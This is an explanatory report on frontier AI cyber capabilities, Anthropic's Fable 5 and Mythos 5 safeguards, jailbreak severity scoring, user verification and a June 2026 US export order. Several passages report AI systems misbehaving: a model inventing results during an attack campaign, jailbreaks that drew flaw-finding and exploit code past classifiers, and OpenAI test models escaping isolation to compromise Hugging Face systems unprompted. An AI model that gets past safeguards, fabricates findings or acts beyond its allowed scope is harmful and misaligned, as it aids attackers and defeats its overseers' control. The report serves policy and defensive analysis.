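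Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most of the hacking tools were unsophisticated and freely available. The new element was the amount of work that a model could coordinate.

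Evidence of wider misuse came a year later. At the start of November 2026 the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

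Attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out a series of hacking steps. Security professionals had designed such software to test their own defenses. Attackers combined it with cheap open models or with commercial model access bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC saw Artex more than any other such program. Attackers reportedly used Artex against the European Commission.

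The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. The tools gave the agents no ability that a typical attacker lacks, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This account and the 2025 campaign show that models much weaker than Mythos Preview are already useful to attackers, but neither shows attackers using one that capable.

### Which defenders benefit

The scholar Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security depends on what it costs an organization to build and manage its capabilities. She thought it was too simple to say, as people often do, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while a defender has to protect everything. Costs differ from one organization to another, so AI could help a large bank more than it helps the bank's attackers while having the opposite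 effect on a small hospital.

Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that attackers can immediately use AI against organizations with little money and old computer systems, while those organizations may lack the staff and equipment to use AI in their own defense. Woodward and Rogoyski extend this reasoning to countries. A country that loses access to frontier models while its adversaries keep theirs is in a similar position, even if its experts are excellent.

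Defenders still face difficulties even when they have access to a model. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an agent try something that may fail, but a defender who lets an agent change a hospital's network has to be sure that the equipment will keep working.

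The NCSC advises organizations to start with basic security. According to Martin, its position in November was that established practices were still relevant, but that AI had left less room for error to organizations that neglect them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Basic practices include installing updates promptly, limiting who can access each system and keeping logs. None of this requires a frontier model, so an allied country that lost access to one could still protect itself against many current attacks.

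But basic security also takes money and staff, and AI is adding to the work. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. Organizations abroad can install these patches without access to the model that found the flaws. However, a European company that writes its own software has to find the flaws in it before anyone can patch them, and a frontier model would help most with finding them.

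## How a public model is kept from dangerous cyber work

Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would offer Mythos 5, in collaboration with the US government, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 therefore has the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5, and only the safeguards keep the public from using that skill.

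### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to repair a flaw that a colleague has already found in a payment form. Safety classifiers check the request, and also the answer in case it contains something dangerous that the request did not reveal. Both look safe, so the programmer gets the answer without noticing the checks.

If someone asks for a working exploit against the same form, the classifiers stop Fable 5 from answering. The user sees a notice, and Anthropic's system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic does the same with certain requests about biology and chemistry, and with attempts to train another model on Fable 5's answers (distillation).

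Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. That probably overstates the gap between it and Mythos 5, since Opus 4.8 completed nearly half as many runs as Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, the test of whole attacks. But Opus 4.8 presumably has its own classifiers, so it may also refuse the requests.

Fortune (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's early data at launch, Fable 5 gave all the answers in at least 95% of sessions. The other sessions, at most 5%, involved the weaker model. That second share was probably higher among programmers and security staff, because the figures also cover people who never ask about code.

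Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, so Anthropic also trained the model itself to decline such requests, and it searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. To allow these searches, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy it said carried "real costs" in its dealings with customers. Anthropic does not expect any of these defenses to be perfect.

Independent testers found Fable 5's safeguards relatively strong. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four frontier models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while an attacker could defeat those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. But a model can pass one such test and still be vulnerable. Five days later, Barton-Cooper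 and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that a jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Four categories of cyber work

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block. It divides cyber work into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
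| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block requests until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow requests |

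Some of the prohibited work is also useful to defenders. For example, a security team might copy data out of its own network to see whether its alarms go off. Anthropic blocks such requests because it thinks answering them would help attackers far more than defenders.

High-risk dual use includes most of what penetration testers do. Companies hire these testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Unlike a criminal, a tester has the owner's permission, but a classifier cannot reliably check this.

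Frontier models are inconsistent about which cyber requests they refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes basing refusals on the content of a request, under rules that each organization can adjust to the risk it accepts. This could make refusals more predictable, but it would not distinguish a security tester from a criminal who makes the same request.

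Anthropic treats the search for software flaws as low-risk or high-risk depending on how hard the flaws are to find. It allows Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but tries to block it from finding very complex ones that normally only top experts can identify. This is difficult to enforce because a request to check a file could turn up either kind, and nobody knows which until the model has checked it.

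Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models cannot find, which also limits how much the public model can help defenders. A European software company that has Fable 5 but not Mythos 5 therefore gets little of the underlying model's advantage in finding flaws. As competitors improve, Anthropic can let Fable 5 find more, but by then the company could get the same help elsewhere.

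### The safety margin

A classifier can mistakenly let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one. Adjusting it to make one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The following invented numbers show the tradeoff. Suppose Fable 5 receives 100,000 security-related requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

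| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked, out of 100 | 80 | 98 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 99,900 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous requests as a share of all those blocked | 7.4% | 1.0% |

The larger margin blocks 18 more dangerous requests, but also 9,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the 18 could have shut down a hospital. But about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, because dangerous requests are rare.

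The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak may unblock only requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic worries more about narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a specific harmful behavior, and most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviors. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Outside testers have started to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index for this. Because the index is general, it does not show how much legitimate security work a model blocks.

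### The retrained classifier

Anthropic tightened the safeguards in June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around them and the US government issued its order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

The 99% figure applies only to this technique. It does not measure how often the classifier stops other jailbreaks or what share of all dangerous requests it catches.

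Anthropic disclosed that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a number. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic had told Fortune at launch that it might block some harmless requests at first.

The new classifier's mistakes mostly affect programmers who use Fable 5. When it wrongly flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the programmer loses the better model in the middle of a task. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the flaws described in the Amazon report, attackers lost almost no capability when the classifier was introduced.

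Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but at the end of June only American organizations had access to it. The government had approved the model's return to a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, foreign defenders therefore had only the version with more false alarms.

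### A scale for jailbreaks

The order set off a dispute about how serious one jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic therefore began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do as much with existing tools | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
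| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines the level:

- CJS-0: informational
- CJS-1: low
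- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to stop it.

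One example that Anthropic rates CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) contrasts this with a CJS-0 example, a model reproducing a simple database attack found in common tutorials.

The same jailbreak can receive different ratings at different times. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have given attackers a large gain in capability and scored high. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

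This moving baseline helps developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. But if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking other companies' models, so the ratings of those jailbreaks could fall even as the overall danger rises. The baseline also favors Anthropic, because by its own account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would score little or nothing for capability gain.

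The scale also combines how much damage a jailbreak could do with how likely attackers are to use it. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help scores lower while its finder keeps it secret than after it leaks. Software security measures the two separately. CVSS rates the severity of a flaw, and EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from both for rating jailbreaks.

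Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks. They object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate the severity. Anthropic's draft makes the criteria public but still has the developer apply them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and eventually having an outside organization do the grading.

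Barton-Cooper and Gleave also praise the program Anthropic set up for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It does not pay researchers, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the June order.

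Other large developers have since backed a similar idea, at least through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so the proposal may have grown out of the CJS draft.

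No government appears to have adopted either scale. Anthropic took feedback from the US government on its draft and hoped a common standard would help governments decide when to act. But it did not propose a level at which governments should intervene, so officials who agreed that a jailbreak was CJS-2 could still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

### Checking the user

Developers can also try to separate defenders from attackers by checking users' identities. OpenAI started a program for this in February 2026, four months before the US order. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), defenders who verify their identity get more freedom to use the company's models for security work. Researchers who need still more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only program.

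In April, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the standard GPT-5.4. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that this version can analyze compiled software, so defenders can look for flaws or malware without the source code. Only the highest access tiers include it, according to SecurityBrief. OpenAI also gave CAISI and UK AISI access to test the model's capabilities and safeguards.

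Verified users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. These limits overlap with Anthropic's prohibited category. Verification mainly allows work that Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, such as authorized penetration testing.

Anthropic has been more selective than OpenAI. By June it had admitted about 200 organizations to Project Glasswing, compared with the thousands of individuals in OpenAI's program, although it was also sharing more capable models. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic expanded access for vetted security teams in October.

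OpenAI argues for giving defenders advanced AI soon. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage before attackers widely obtain the same capabilities. Giving many defenders access makes better use of that period than giving it to a few, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal or misuse.

Verifying users also does not prevent mistakes by the model. During OpenAI's internal cyber tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target the company. OpenAI therefore combines verification with other protections, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among them.

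Verification could help foreign defenders but also put their access at risk. A hospital in Lyon might get a more permissive model by proving its identity, without needing one of the few places in Glasswing. But Anthropic responded to an order in June by shutting off Fable 5 for everyone, because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. A developer that had verified every user's nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users.

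## The order of June 2026, from the letter to its withdrawal

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told US officials several times that it planned to release Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had reviewed and tested the model without finding significant concerns. Three days after the release, the department prohibited Anthropic from offering the model to foreigners without a license.

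### From the release to the first phone call

UK AISI had already gotten past some of the safeguards by June 9. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who attack models to test them), wrote that day that AISI had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, its testers could sometimes make the model carry out several malicious steps in a row. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that AISI called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak.

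Amazon researchers, who were also testing Fable 5, found prompts that got it to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so it had little obvious reason to want Fable 5 withdrawn.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy called Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

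Amazon's warning may not have come about by accident. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

On Friday, officials called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. People on Anthropic's side say the officials mentioned a national security threat but did not describe it. An administration official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., after the deadline had passed.

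### What the June 12 letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had to obtain an individual license before it exported, reexported or transferred either model. The requirement covered every country and included deemed exports to foreigners in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic could apply through the ordinary online portal for export licenses and that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

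Accounts differ on whether the letter gave a reason. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could name a type of risk covered by the regulations without citing an incident or test result. Lawyers doubted that the provisions he cited apply to hosted access.

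A New York Times article republished in the Philadelphia Inquirer suggested that the order covered even green card holders. That is probably wrong. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter followed the EAR's definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic could not comply with the order by blocking only connections from abroad, because the order also covered use of Fable 5 by foreign nationals inside the United States. If someone in Chicago opened Claude on the evening of June 12, their internet address could show roughly where they were, but not whether they were an American citizen or a Brazilian exchange student. The order took effect at once, so the company had no time to build a system for checking nationality.

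Business accounts posed the same problem, because one American customer can have employees in several countries. One such customer, Legion LegalTech, had staff in Canada. It sued the government on June 23 to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organizations Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic might have been able to keep serving the American organizations, but both it and they would have had to keep their foreign employees away from the model. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

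By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. AWS had offered the model through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, a service that Anthropic operates and could shut down without asking AWS. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page on the outage tracker IsDown, classed the withdrawal as "minor" because every other model on Bedrock still worked.

The shutdown also affected people who had no direct dealings with Anthropic. GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the release. On June 12 it suspended the model in every version of Copilot, including the mobile app and the tools built into code editors. Copilot users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that the order did not cover.

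### What the administration says happened

The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left as White House AI czar but still advised the administration. On June 13 he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

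Unnamed officials gave a similar account. One told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported.

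People close to Anthropic say that the company never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call officials demanded it remove the models without explaining why. Anthropic may still have guessed the reason, since Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak. Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to take the models down and that it had not done so before the letter came. Only the people on those calls know whether Amodei refused to repair the models or was willing to repair them but declined to withdraw them within 90 minutes.

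Officials also had older reasons to distrust the company. Several weeks earlier, the administration had approved 111 organizations, many of them abroad, to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan report that other news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any basis for the suspicion. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off access without such a threat.

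*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti's source did not explain how they knew. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Still, such a suspicion would fit the letter, in which Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, better than Amazon's report does.

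### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

On June 30, Anthropic reported fuller tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could all reproduce the single exploit that had been demonstrated. The company concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

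Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions any defender would ask.

These arguments concern only what Amazon obtained from Fable 5, and an official could reasonably worry about how much more someone could have obtained with the same technique. AISI's results also fit awkwardly with Anthropic's June 12 statement that no one had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Davies had written three days earlier that AISI's jailbreak produced malicious answers. Anthropic may have judged those answers harmless in practice, or no more useful than what other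 models provide, but it did not discuss them in the statement.

According to Anthropic, CAISI judged even the original safeguards extremely strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. But the judgment is known only through Anthropic, which benefits from it. Neither CAISI's results nor Amazon's report appears to be public.

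### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration since early in the year. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March, which required the military to stop using its models and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before applied that label to an American business.

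Some critics therefore saw the June order as another punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that easier to believe on June 13, when he wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks wrote on X that anyone who tied the order to the earlier dispute was wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the two were "completely unrelated".

Critics also asked why the government had acted against Anthropic alone when GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had described. An official answered that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos. Epoch AI's index gives this some support, since it put Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. But Amazon had not shown that its technique unlocked the abilities that put Mythos ahead. OpenAI did limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on June 26, but Anthropic had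 received an order backed by criminal penalties.

Other evidence counts against revenge as the main motive. White House and intelligence officials had been looking for a way to end the Pentagon dispute and were advancing a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Post reported that the NSA had nonetheless urged emergency export controls before the release of Fable 5. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that NSA officials took no part in the decision on June 12. Both reports can be true if the agency argued for controls earlier and others decided to impose them.

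Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which rested on different statutes. In August a judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the other, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The California ruling makes the suspicion about the June order more plausible, but that case concerned the Pentagon's conduct, and Lutnick signed the export order.

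### Mythos 5 returns first

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. That day about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that the order had taken the models away from defenders. Anthropic's staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can yet build.

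Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on June 18. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same capability and what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted answers by June 26.

On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, this time addressed to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He attached a list of organizations that could have Mythos 5 without a license. It contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at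 any time. On June 30 he sent a third letter withdrawing the controls altogether.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for every foreign person, anywhere | License required for every foreign person, anywhere |
| June 26 | No change | No license for the listed organizations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees |
| June 30 | No license required | No license required |

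The June 12 letter had never stopped Anthropic from serving Americans, so the listed organizations needed the second letter for their foreign employees. Once it covered them, nobody had to sort staff by nationality. A German engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but a German company could not. Fable 5 came back later, although it has the stronger safeguards. It was meant for the general public, so a list of approved users would have been of little use.

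Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Japanese company Classmethod found it working again on Amazon Bedrock that day, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Foreign members of Project Glasswing no longer needed a license for Mythos 5, but Anthropic voluntarily accepted a continued limit on their access, saying on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on giving them the model.

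### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published its commitments to the government on June 30:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for testing. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before the public does.
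- It will take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's executive order of June 2 created.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had cooperated with the government on pre-release testing for almost two years. The company did not say how early officials would get each model or how much computing power they would have, and it did not promise to hold back a model if they objected. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points to a commercial reason for cooperating. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government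 might switch off again.

### Why Commerce lifted the controls

Lutnick explained the decision only in general terms. In the June 26 letter, he cited "significant progress" in the talks, "appropriate safeguards" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. On June 30, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

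The classifier that blocks Amazon's technique is the obvious explanation for the decision on Fable 5, but it cannot explain the decision on Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design. The list of trusted organizations could explain why Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5 on June 26, but four days later the department dropped the license requirement for everyone else. Anthropic's promises probably influenced both decisions, since Lutnick mentioned them and they applied to both models. The lawsuit, the complaints from Congress and the protests of security experts may also have mattered, though no official has given them as a reason.

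In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. His reference to CAISI makes its unpublished findings more important. If CAISI warned of a serious risk before June 12, its later praise for the original safeguards is hard to understand, and if it did not, Kessler has not identified who did.

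## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's order could cover foreign users only if Anthropic exports something when they use Claude. Anthropic runs the model on a server and sends users an answer, not a copy of the model. Under the rules in force in June 2026, this was probably not an export, and the government's case was weakest for foreigners inside the United States. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

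### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the June 12 letter on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and a provision of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1).

**Military intelligence.** Section 744.22 restricts exports to the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of countries in two embargo groups, such as Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists agencies such as Russia's GRU. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR that it knows is meant for one of these services.

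Paragraph (b) lets BIS send is-informed letters, which tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach these services. The requirement applies even if the company knows nothing suspicious about its customer. BIS has a similar power over exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, as Just Security notes.

BIS can impose a license requirement by letter on its own, but the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications for export licenses, S&P Global reports.

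The June letter applied to every country, although section 744.22 concerns only a few. The government's best defense is that items can be diverted. A GRU officer could open an account under a French name and connect through a French internet address, so a ban limited to the named countries would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it calls requiring a license for every foreign person on these grounds "without precedent".

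The diversion argument is too broad. A Russian officer could use a false name to get almost any online product, so the argument would let BIS use a rule about a few countries to restrict nearly any American service worldwide. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to the Harvard Law Review. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* pointed out that he did not mention the cybersecurity concerns that had led to the order.

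Under the regulation, BIS also reviews license applications "with a presumption of denial". That presumption makes sense for the GRU, but if BIS had applied it to the June order, a German bank or one of Anthropic's own Canadian researchers would have had to overcome it too.

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code is meant for new technologies that the existing control lists do not cover. It requires several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must include a public comment period. The secretary of commerce then controls the identified technologies, and can use "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export needs a license.

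Congress did authorize letters like Lutnick's, but there is a dispute over whether the departments have to identify the technology first. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if officials had to invite public comment before imposing it. But the power covers only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which describes the identification process. "Interim" could refer to the time between identifying a technology and publishing a permanent rule. There is no public sign that the government had put Claude, or frontier models generally, through this process.

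The statute also requires the secretary to consider restricted countries, end uses and end users when setting the level of control. Lutnick imposed the same requirement on Canada as on Russia, so it is hard to see how he took these factors into account.

### Weights, dangerous answers or any use

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, the dangerous answers it can give, and any use of the running model.

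The case for controlling model weights is the strongest, because a company that sends them abroad has clearly transferred something. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. It might also have affected hosting abroad, since AWS offered Fable 5 from Stockholm and presumably kept a copy of the weights there. It would not have stopped a customer in Stockholm from using a copy hosted in Virginia.

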